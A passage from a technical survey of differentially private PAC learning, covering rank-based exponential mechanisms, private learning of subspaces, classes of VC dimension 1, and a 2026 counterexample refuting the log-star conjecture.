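Neighbouring datasets here differ by one added or deleted record. For any two neighbours S and T, there must be a map that sends each candidate on the list for S to a candidate on the list for T and satisfies four conditions:

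1. The score of any fixed candidate differs by at most 1 between S and T.
2. A candidate on both lists maps to itself. A candidate that is missing from the list for T maps to one of strictly higher rank.
3. For every h on the list for T and every t ≥ 1, at most B^t candidates of rank ρ(h) − t map to h.
4. The score of a candidate on S differs by at most 1 from the score of its image on T.

The mechanism never computes this map, which appears only in the proof.

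**Why δ covers the vanishing candidates.** Suppose g is on the list for S but not for T, and maps to h, whose rank is higher by t. The score of g is at most 1 above that of h, but its rank bonus is lower by tλ. With the chosen λ, the weight of g on S is therefore at most (δ/(8B))^t times the weight of h on T. At most B^t candidates with this rank gap map to h, so together they weigh at most (δ/8)^t times as much as h. Summed over all t and h, the vanishing candidates weigh at most δ/4 times the total weight on T. The total weights on S and T differ by a factor of less than 2, so on S the mechanism outputs a vanishing candidate with probability at most δ/2.

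A candidate on both lists has the same rank on each, and the usual argument limits the change in its probability to a factor of e^ε. The vanishing candidates also shift the total weight slightly, and the other δ/2 accounts for this shift.

The bonus can make the mechanism prefer a candidate of high rank to one with a better score. With probability at least 1 − β, the score of the output is below the best score on the list by at most

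(2/ε)·(R·ln(16B/δ) + ln(N/β)),

where N is the number of candidates and R is the difference between the highest and lowest rank on the list. If the list never changes and all ranks are 0, then R = 0 and the mechanism is the ordinary exponential mechanism, with pure privacy.

### Linear subspaces

Let the domain be all vectors with D coordinates in some field, such as the real numbers or bits. Each concept is a linear subspace V of dimension at most d and labels a vector 1 if it lies in V. This class has both VC and Littlestone dimension d. The VC dimension is at least d because any d linearly independent vectors are shattered. The Littlestone dimension is at most d because an online learner that predicts 1 exactly on the span of the positive examples so far makes at most d mistakes, since each mistake adds a dimension to the span.

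The private learner keeps only the positive examples, the vectors with label 1. Its candidates are all subspaces of dimension at most d that some of these vectors span, including the zero subspace. A candidate's score is the number of positive examples it contains, and its rank is its codimension, D minus its dimension, so the learner prefers small subspaces.

For example, let D = 3, d = 2, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−6), and suppose 100 positive examples lie on one line through the origin and a single vector u lies off it. The plane through the line and u contains all 101 examples, but it disappears from the list if we delete u. It has one more example than the line and one unit of rank less, so its weight is e^(−0.25·63.6), or about δ/8, times that of the line, and the learner almost always outputs the line. If 100 vectors in the plane lie off the line instead, deleting one no longer removes the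 plane from the list. The plane then contains 200 examples and weighs about 7,000 times as much as the line.

To check the conditions, suppose we delete one vector u from the data. The map sends each candidate V to the span of the remaining vectors in V. If V is still on the list, it maps to itself. Otherwise the remaining vectors no longer span V, and its image has one dimension less, so its rank rises by 1. Only one vanishing candidate can map to a given subspace W, namely the span of W and u, so B = 1. V and its image contain the same remaining vectors, so their scores differ by at most 1. When we add a vector, every candidate stays on the list and maps to itself.

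In the realizable setting, every positive example lies in the target subspace, and so does every candidate. The learner therefore never labels a point outside the target 1, and its only mistakes on the sample are positive examples that it misses. The span of all positive examples is on the list and misses none. The ranks differ by at most d, and n examples give at most (en/d)^d candidates. The number of mistakes is then at most

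(2/ε)·(d·ln(16/δ) + d·ln(en/d) + ln(2/β))

with probability at least 1 − β/2. Since the output belongs to the class, the VC bound extends this to new points. The learner is proper and needs on the order of

(d·log(1/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε)

examples. D does not appear, and the dependence on d is linear, which is the best possible even without privacy.

For d = 10, α = 0.1, β = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^(−6), about 20,500 examples bring the error on the sample below 5%, whatever D is. The bound for the 2008 learner on 1,000-bit vectors is about 310,000 examples for an error of 10% on new points, and this bound grows in proportion to D.

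Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *On Differentially Private Linear Algebra*, gave a learner for subspaces whose sample size grows with d². The learner goes through the vectors in order and collects each one that is linearly independent of those already collected. It then removes this set and repeats until no vectors are left. The sets span at most d different subspaces, each contained in the one before, and deleting one vector changes the number of sets with a given span by at most 1. Starting from the highest dimension, the learner looks for a subspace spanned by enough sets, on the order of log(d/δ)/ε. In the worst case it passes over almost that many sets in each of d dimensions, with up to d vectors in each set, which gives the factor d².

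The older learner runs in polynomial time. Moran and Yan do not claim this for theirs, which chooses from up to (en/d)^d subspaces. Kaplan and colleagues had asked for an efficient learner with a better dependence on d, which remains an open problem.

The result also applies to systems of linear equations in which each person's record is one equation. Writing the equation a·x = b as the vector (a, −b) turns a solvable system in d variables into vectors that span at most d dimensions. The mechanism selects a subspace that contains almost all of these vectors. Any x that solves the equations in this subspace solves almost all the original ones. For constant α, β, ε and δ, O(d) equations are enough.

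### A rank for every class

A general class has no dimensions to count, so Moran and Yan define the rank through the Littlestone dimension. Let C have Littlestone dimension d ≥ 1. The candidates are all functions h such that, on every set of d + 1 points, some concept in C agrees with h.

Such a function h has rank at least r if, for every j from 1 to r and every set of at most d + 1 − j points, the concepts in C that agree with h on that set have Littlestone dimension at least j. A high rank means that a few labels of h rule out little of the class. The ranks run from 0 to d.

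Lines in the real plane, a class with d = 2, show how this works. Exactly three kinds of function look like a line on every three points:

- The function that is 0 everywhere has rank 2, because lines that avoid a given point still have dimension 2.
- A function that is 1 at a single point p has rank 1, because lines through p have dimension 1.
- A line has rank 0, because two of its points determine it.

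For subspaces of dimension at most d, the general rank of V is d minus the dimension of V when D is larger than d. This differs from the codimension only by a constant, which does not affect the mechanism.

Every function h of rank r has a witness, a set of at most d − r points on which no other function of rank r or higher agrees with h. For a line, two of its points are a witness, and for the function that is 0 everywhere the empty set is enough. Moran and Yan fix one witness for each function in advance and construct the list for a sample as follows:

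1. Group the possible candidates by their labels on the sample points.
2. In each group, go through the ranks from d down to 0. Select every function, except those that agree with an already selected function of higher rank on that function's witness.

For lines, this selects the function that is 0 everywhere, the single-point function at each sample point, and the line through each pair of sample points. A line through only one sample point is not selected, because it agrees with the single-point function on the sample.

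If a candidate g disappears when S changes to T, then the list for T contains a function h of higher rank that has the same labels as g on the points of T and agrees with g on the witness of h. The map sends g to h. For example, if we delete the sample point a, the line through a and b maps to the single-point function at b, unless the line contains a third sample point and therefore stays on the list. The second and fourth conditions follow directly.

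The third condition requires a count, for which Moran and Yan use a method from model theory. A finite family of functions is good if, at every point, less than a fraction 1/(2(d + 1)) of its members disagree with the majority. A family of Littlestone dimension k with more than (2(d + 1))^k members contains a good family of at least two. If the family is not good, some point splits it into two parts that each have at least a fraction 1/(2(d + 1)) of the members. One part has a lower Littlestone dimension, and the argument repeats with that part. It reaches a good family after at most k steps.

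The majority vote of a good family with at least two members has a higher rank than the family's lowest-ranked member. On any d + 1 points, more than half of the members each agree with the vote on all of them. So among the members that agree with the vote on a few given points, two differ at some further point. Placing that point as the root above their two trees gives a tree one level deeper.

So the functions selected at one rank within one group cannot include a good family of two or more. The family's majority vote would have a higher rank, so the procedure would already have selected either the vote or a function whose witness covers it. At least one member of the family agrees with the vote on that witness, so the procedure would have skipped that member.

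The count gives at most (2(d + 1))^t selected functions at rank gap t in one group when applied to the functions that agree with h on its witness. The candidates that map to h belong to at most two groups, so the third condition holds with B = 4(d + 1). The logarithm of the total number of candidates is of order d·log n, and the ranks differ by at most d. The mechanism's error bound then gives the bound in the table, which contains log d because B grows with d. The bound for subspaces does not contain log d because B = 1 there. With the same parameters as before, about 26,200 examples bring the error on the sample below 5% for any class with d = 10, compared with 20,500 for subspaces.

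The output may lie outside C, but on any d + 1 points it agrees with some concept in C. The class of all such functions still has Littlestone dimension d, because a path in a mistake tree of depth d + 1 involves only d + 1 points. Its VC dimension is therefore at most d, so the ordinary VC bound applies and the learner cannot simply memorise the sample.

The new bound is optimal up to the logarithmic factor for classes whose VC and Littlestone dimensions are both d, since even a learner without privacy needs on the order of d examples. This argument gives no such lower bound for classes of much smaller VC dimension, but Stemmer and Tsfadia proved in November 2026 that some classes of VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension d need on the order of d log d examples to learn privately.

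## 2025 to November 2026: the log-star conjecture and its refutation

For classes whose VC dimension v is far below their Littlestone dimension d, the general bounds known in October 2026 were far apart. The lower bound was of order v + log* d, and Moran and Yan had just proved an upper bound of order d log d. With v = 2 and d = 1,000, and ignoring constants, these bounds are 6 and about 10,000 examples.

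The log-star conjecture states that, apart from factors that depend on α, β, ε and δ, every class can be learned privately from a number of examples polynomial in v and log* d. Since log* d hardly grows with d, private learning would then need little more than a power of the VC dimension, which is near the lower end of the range.

Thresholds need about log* d examples, and halfspaces need a number polynomial in the dimension and log* of the number of values per coordinate. In 2025 Yan conjectured, based on the halfspace result, that log* d is the right dependence in general, and proved it for every class of VC dimension 1. Karni and Tsfadia noted in 2026 that nobody had found a class that needs many more examples than Yan conjectured.

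### Classes of VC dimension 1 are trees

Suppose the domain is the set of places Europe, France, Paris, Lyon, Asia and Japan. The class has one concept for each place, which is 1 on that place and on every place that contains it, and one concept that is 0 everywhere. The concept for Paris is 1 on Paris, France and Europe. The VC dimension is 1, because no concept is 1 on both Paris and Japan, and none is 1 on Paris and 0 on France.

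Shai Ben-David had observed that every class of VC dimension 1 has this form after a relabelling. The relabelling fixes any concept f in the class and describes every concept by the points where it differs from f. This changes neither the VC dimension nor the Littlestone dimension, and f becomes the function that is 0 everywhere. If some concept is 1 on both x and y, the class cannot also contain one concept that is 1 on x but not y and another that is 1 on y but not x, because these three and f would shatter the pair. So every concept that is 1 on one of the points, say x, is also 1 on the other. The points on which a concept is 1 therefore form a single path in a tree, from some node up to the root.

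Thresholds are a tree with one long branch, and point functions are a tree with many branches of length 1. A path of k points contains k thresholds, and a class of Littlestone dimension d contains at most 2^(d+1) thresholds, so no path is longer than that. Yan's learner uses this limit:

1. Divide the sample into blocks. In each block, find the points that are 1 under every concept that fits the block. They form a path that starts at the root. Record its length.
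2. Compute an approximate median of these lengths with the private interior-point algorithm of Cohen and colleagues.
3. Let every block whose path is at least this long vote for its point at that depth. Select a point with the choosing mechanism.
4. Output the function that is 1 on the path from the selected point to the root and 0 elsewhere, and undo the relabelling.

If the target is the concept for Paris, one block may establish only Europe, another Europe and France, and a third Europe, France and Paris. The median length is 2, and the second and third blocks both vote for France. All votes go to the same point because the target fits every block, so every block's path is part of the target's path. One record affects only one block, so it affects only one length and one vote.

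Each block's path is accurate. If it stops short of the target, some concept that fits the block is 0 on the next point of the target's path, and therefore on all points beyond it. That concept misses everything the block's path misses, and the VC bound guarantees that the concept's error is small. The output path is at least as long as some block's path and no longer than the target's, so it is also accurate.

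The lengths are numbers up to 2^(d+1), and log* of that is about log* d. The learner therefore needs on the order of

log* d · log²(log* d/(εβδ)) · log(1/(αβ)) / (αε)

examples. In terms of d, this matches the lower bound of Alon and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound from halfspaces contained log* |X| instead, and the domain can be arbitrarily larger than d.

The output may lie outside the class, for example if the class has concepts for cities and continents but none for countries. Yan also gave a proper learner, which continues down the tree from the selected point. At each node it counts the examples with label 0 below each child. If some child has few, any concept below that child is accurate enough. Otherwise there are at most on the order of 1/α children, and the exponential mechanism can choose among them using few examples. This walk adds on the order of 1/(α^2.5·ε)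 examples, up to logarithmic factors. For classes of VC dimension 1, the number of extra examples that proper learning needs is thus at most a power of 1/α under approximate privacy, but unbounded under pure privacy.

At VC dimension 2 the tree disappears, because two points can receive all four labellings.

### The open problem at COLT 2026

In *Invited Open Problem*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in summer 2026, Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) asked whether private learning is much harder than ordinary learning. Any class that a real computer can handle is finite, so log |C| examples are enough to learn it privately. Online learning sometimes requires log |C| mistakes even when the VC dimension is tiny, as with thresholds, but there was no evidence of such a gap for private learning.

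They asked in particular whether the log-star conjecture holds. They also asked for a sequence of finite classes of growing size in which log |C| exceeds every polynomial in the VC dimension and private learners need on the order of log |C| examples.

In *VALG*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a system of AI agents on the problem and obtained a partial result that agrees with the conjecture. For small δ, if a class consists of independent parts of VC dimension 1 on separate pieces of the domain, the number of examples it needs is the sum, over the parts, of log* of each part's Littlestone dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

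According to Stemmer and Tsfadia, Dharangutte and Sanyal's *New lower bounds for private PAC learning* (October 2026) gives classes with the same VC dimension and the same Littlestone dimension whose private sample complexities differ by a polynomial factor. The two dimensions therefore cannot determine the sample complexity up to logarithmic factors. The result left the log-star conjecture open.

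### The counterexample

Stemmer and Tsfadia refuted the conjecture in November 2026. For every L ≥ 4, they constructed a finite class H_L with VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L. Every (1, n^(−1.1))-differentially private algorithm, proper or improper, that (1/10, 1/10)-PAC learns H_L in the realizable setting needs n = Ω(L log L) examples.

This lower bound rules out any upper bound polynomial in v and log* d, or even in v and log d. It also shows that Moran and Yan's upper bound is optimal up to a constant factor, even for classes of VC dimension 2.

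Stemmer and Tsfadia disclose that they obtained the initial constructions and proofs in long interactions with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They tracked which directions were still open and which had failed, then simplified the results.

### Lines on a stack of sheets

The construction starts from lines in the plane, a class with VC and Littlestone dimension 2 that is learnable from a constant number of examples under approximate privacy.

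A second sheet of paper has the same line, shifted up by an amount s that is part of the target. An input on the second sheet consists of a point and a claimed value of s. Its label is 1 only if the point is on the shifted line and the claim is correct. Suppose the point (1, 3) on the first sheet has label 1, and so does (4, 14) on the second sheet with the claim s = 5. Moving the second point down by 5 gives (4, 9), so the first line passes through (1, 3) and (4, 9). These two examples determine both lines.

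With more sheets, each line is a shifted copy of the one before, and an input on sheet j includes a list of the first j − 1 shifts. Each sheet uses its own horizontal coordinates, so points from different sheets never coincide after a shift. The VC dimension is still 2. If three inputs can all have label 1 at once, then whenever the one on the highest sheet and one of the others both have label 1, they determine every line up to that sheet, and therefore the label of the third input.

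The Littlestone dimension grows with the number of sheets. Even a learner that knows the lines on the first j sheets cannot predict the next shift, so an adversary can force one more mistake on every new sheet.

This class is still easy to learn privately. If the examples include correct lists, the learner can move every point back to the first sheet, where it only has to learn one line. The counterexample prevents this by hiding which sheets belong together.

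### Hidden sequences of nested sets

In H_L, each sheet's name is a set of words. The examples come from m = L − 2 sheets whose names are nested, F_1 ⊂ F_2 ⊂ … ⊂ F_m. The learner does not know this sequence in advance and sees only the names of the sheets in its sample.

For L = 4, a word is a string of 81 letters from an alphabet of 81 letters. Each word is the name of a sheet, and so is each set of 81 words that agree everywhere except at one position. One further sheet, the reference sheet, has the set of all words as its name. There are about 10^155 sheets in total. A hidden sequence consists of a word, F_1, and a set F_2 that contains it. For larger L, Stemmer and Tsfadia repeat the construction, using the words of one stage as the positions in the words of the next.

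The proof needs two properties of the family. Given all but one set of a hidden sequence, exactly r = (m + 1)^4 sets could fill the gap, and no two of them add the same new word. For L = 4, F_1 could be any of the 81 words in F_2. If F_1 is known instead, F_2 could leave any of the 81 positions open, and two such sets have only the word in F_1 in common.

The other property is that among any three sheets, two already determine the smallest sheet that contains all three. For example, if three words agree everywhere except at one position, any two of them determine that sheet. Otherwise, two of them differ in at least two positions, and only the reference sheet contains both. The property would fail if a sheet could leave any selection of positions open. If three words each differed from a fourth word at a different position, a sheet containing two of them would need two open positions, but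 a sheet containing all three would need three.

### Why the VC dimension stays at 2

Several sequences can now pass through the same sheet, so a simple list of shifts no longer works. Instead, the target gives every sheet D except the reference sheet a secret tag. The tag consists of a key, which is a number from a public list, and an adjustment A_D, which is a random line. The target also contains a random line T for the reference sheet. The line on a sheet B is

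T + the sum of c_D · A_D over all tagged sheets D that contain B, including B itself,

where c_D is the sum of the keys of all sheets that have no word in common with D. Adding lines means adding their heights at each horizontal coordinate. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, so that a random line has a uniformly random height at every coordinate.

An input on sheet B consists of the name B, a point, and a claimed list of the tags of all sheets that do not contain B. Its label is 1 if the list is correct and the point is on the line of B.

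With the correct list for a sheet C, one can convert the line on C into the line on any sheet B inside C. The two lines differ only by the terms c_D · A_D for sheets D that contain B but not C, and the tags of these sheets are on C's list. The keys in c_D belong to sheets disjoint from D. These sheets cannot contain B, which lies in D, so they cannot contain C either, and their keys are also on the list. The list cannot be used to convert to a larger sheet, because it omits the tags of all sheets around C.

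If three distinct inputs can all have label 1 at once, two of their sheets determine the smallest sheet C that contains all three. When the inputs on those two sheets have label 1, their lists are correct and together contain C's list, so one can move both points to C, where they determine the line. This determines the correct list and the line on the third sheet, so the third input must also have label 1. No three inputs can therefore receive all eight labellings, and the VC dimension is 2.

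An online learner can use the same conversion. From two examples with label 1, it learns the line on some sheet C and on every sheet inside C. After that, it makes a mistake only when an input on a sheet outside C has label 1, and it can then replace C with a larger sheet that contains both. This can happen at most m times, so the learner makes at most m + 2 = L mistakes. An adversary that moves up through a nested sequence can force L mistakes.

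### Naming a word is hard under privacy

Stemmer and Tsfadia derive their lower bound from a simpler task. A sequence of nested sets, the largest of which is F_m, is chosen at random and hidden from the algorithm. Each of n records is blank with probability 1/2 and otherwise contains the name of a random set from the sequence. The algorithm must output any word in F_m. Without privacy, one non-blank record is enough, because every word in any of the sets is also in F_m.

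For a private algorithm, suppose we pick one level j of the sequence and replace every record that contains F_j with a blank one. Even given all the other sets, there are then r equally likely possibilities for F_j. No word outside F_(j−1) belongs to more than one of them, so the output belongs to F_j but not to F_(j−1) with probability at most 1/r.

Now restore the records. If there were N_j of them, group privacy at ε = 1 allows this probability to grow by a factor of e^(N_j), plus δ(e^(N_j) − 1)/(e − 1). Each record contains F_j with probability 1/(2m), so the average of e^(N_j) is

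μ = (1 + (e − 1)/(2m))^n.

Every word in F_m first appears at exactly one level, so we can add up the bounds for the m levels. The probability of success is at most

mμ/r + mδ(μ − 1)/(e − 1).

The next part shows that a private learner for H_L would give an algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 4/5. If n is at most m/4 and δ is at most 1/n, then μ is below 1.25 and the bound is below 0.68, which is a contradiction. So n must exceed m/4 when δ is at most 1/n.

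With δ = n^(−1.1), the product mδ is at most of order m^(−0.1), and m/r is smaller still, so the bound can reach 4/5 only if μ is at least of order m^0.1. Since ln μ is at most (e − 1)n/(2m), n must be at least of order m log m. A level appears in n/(2m) records on average, and the algorithm needs on the order of log m records at a level to react to it reliably.

For L = 1,000 and δ = 10^(−6), the explicit form of the inequality requires at least 8,397 examples. Without privacy, 1,052 examples are enough for any learner that fits its sample to reach α = β = 0.1, whatever the value of L.

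### The role of delta

For a fixed δ, Stemmer and Tsfadia's lower bound is of order

L · log(1 + min(L³, 1/(Lδ))).

The bound is of order L log L if δ is at most L^(−1.1). If δ is around 1/L, the logarithm is a constant, so the bound is only linear in L. For δ above 1/L, the bound is of order 1/δ.

When δ is that large, an algorithm can take a few random records and output a word from one that is not blank. Like the algorithm that publishes a random record, it is private with ε = 0 and δ of order 1/n, so on the order of 1/δ records are enough. The theorem rules out such methods by requiring δ = n^(−1.1). With δ = 1/n, the proof still gives a bound of order L.

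### How a good predictor reveals a word

It remains to show that a private learner for H_L can solve the word task. Given n records, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random target, meaning the line T and all the keys and adjustments.
2. Turn each record into a labelled example. A blank record becomes a fixed dummy input with label 0. For a sheet name B, write down the correct list, choose a random horizontal coordinate of B, and compute the height of the line there in binary. Show this height with its last bit set to 1, and use the true last bit as the label.
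3. Run the private learner on these examples to obtain a hypothesis h.
4. Test every sheet D, as described below, and discard some of them.
5. Assemble a word from the remaining sheets.

Changing one record changes one example, and steps 4 and 5 use only h and the random target, so the whole procedure is as private as the learner. Step 4 tests about 10^155 sheets even for L = 4, but the running time doesn't affect the lower bound, which is only on the number of examples.

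To test D, the algorithm tries every possible key for D and leaves the rest of the target unchanged. There are about 100 times as many possible keys as sheets. For each key, the algorithm recomputes the lists and lines, then measures how often h predicts the missing last bit correctly on each sheet B. If D's real key scores best on any B, the algorithm discards D.

**The set F_m almost always survives.** The key of a sheet D affects the line on B only if D and B share no word. All sheets in the sample lie inside F_m, so the key of F_m does not affect their lines. Their lists do not include it either, because a list omits the tags of all sheets that contain B. The hypothesis h is therefore independent of this key, and each sheet's best-scoring key is the real one with probability at most 1 divided by the number of keys. Over all sheets, the probability of discarding F_m is below 1%.

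**Sheets disjoint from F_m almost never survive.** If h has error at most 1/10, its error on the non-dummy half of the examples is at most 1/5, so on at least one hidden sheet B it predicts at least 4/5 of the missing bits correctly under the real key. Changing the key of a sheet D that is disjoint from F_m changes the coefficient of the adjustment of F_m, which adds a nonzero multiple of that adjustment to the line on B. The sample contains the adjustment only in a fixed combination with T, which reveals nothing about the adjustment alone. Under a wrong key, the line on B is therefore completely random given h, and h predicts only about half of the bits correctly. Since h does better under the real key, the algorithm discards D.

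With probability at least 86%, F_m therefore survives and shares a word with every other surviving sheet. The algorithm cannot identify F_m among the survivors, but it can still construct a word in F_m. Each sheet prescribes letters at certain positions and leaves the others open. At each position, the algorithm uses a letter that some surviving sheet prescribes, or an arbitrary letter if none does. Any other survivor that prescribes a letter where F_m does must prescribe the same one, because the two sheets share a word. The resulting word therefore belongs to F_m.

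### VC dimension 1 and VC dimension 2

Yan's theorem still holds, so the dependence on the Littlestone dimension d changes abruptly between VC dimension 1 and 2. Classes of VC dimension 1 need about log* d examples, but some classes of VC dimension 2 need on the order of d log d.

Other classes of VC dimension 2 are still easy to learn privately. One such class consists of thresholds on 2^(L−1) − 1 points, with an extra point whose label is independent of the threshold. It has VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension L, like H_L, but about log* L examples are enough to learn it privately. So no formula in the VC and Littlestone dimensions alone can give the number of examples that private learning needs, even up to a polynomial.

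### Lower bounds in terms of the size of the class

The class H_L refutes the conjecture but does little to answer the other COLT question, because H_L is enormous. H_4 already has more than 10^(10^157) concepts, and the number of sheets grows like a tower of exponentials whose height is about L. The lower bound of order L log L is therefore only slightly larger than log* |H_L|.

Stemmer and Tsfadia constructed much smaller classes for a second theorem. These classes H′_m have VC dimension 2, and log log log |H′_m| is of order m log m. For the same α, β, ε and δ as before, every private learner, proper or improper, needs at least on the order of

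m log m, and hence log log log |H′_m|,

examples.

They dropped the lines and tags to save space. A concept is now a single word, an input is a possible last sheet, and the label is 1 if the sheet contains the word. The sheets come from a finite group. Half the examples are random last sheets, which almost never contain the word. The other half are last sheets that contain a randomly chosen earlier sheet of the hidden sequence.

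Since there are no keys to test, the proof uses the structure of the group to show that any fixed hypothesis is accurate for only a tiny share of the hidden sequences. It assigns each of these sequences to one level. When only the sheet at that level varies, less than a 1/m^4 share of the resulting sequences are assigned to the same level and still have the hypothesis accurate for them. This share plays the role of 1/r in the word task, and the privacy calculation is almost the same.

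The general upper bound in terms of size is still the 2008 bound of order log |H|. For a class of 2^1,000 concepts, log |H| is 1,000 and log log log |H| is about 3. The second theorem therefore answers the COLT question only in part. Nobody has found a sequence of classes of constant VC dimension for which privacy requires order log |H| examples. Neither theorem rules out a general upper bound for such classes that grows only with log log |H|.
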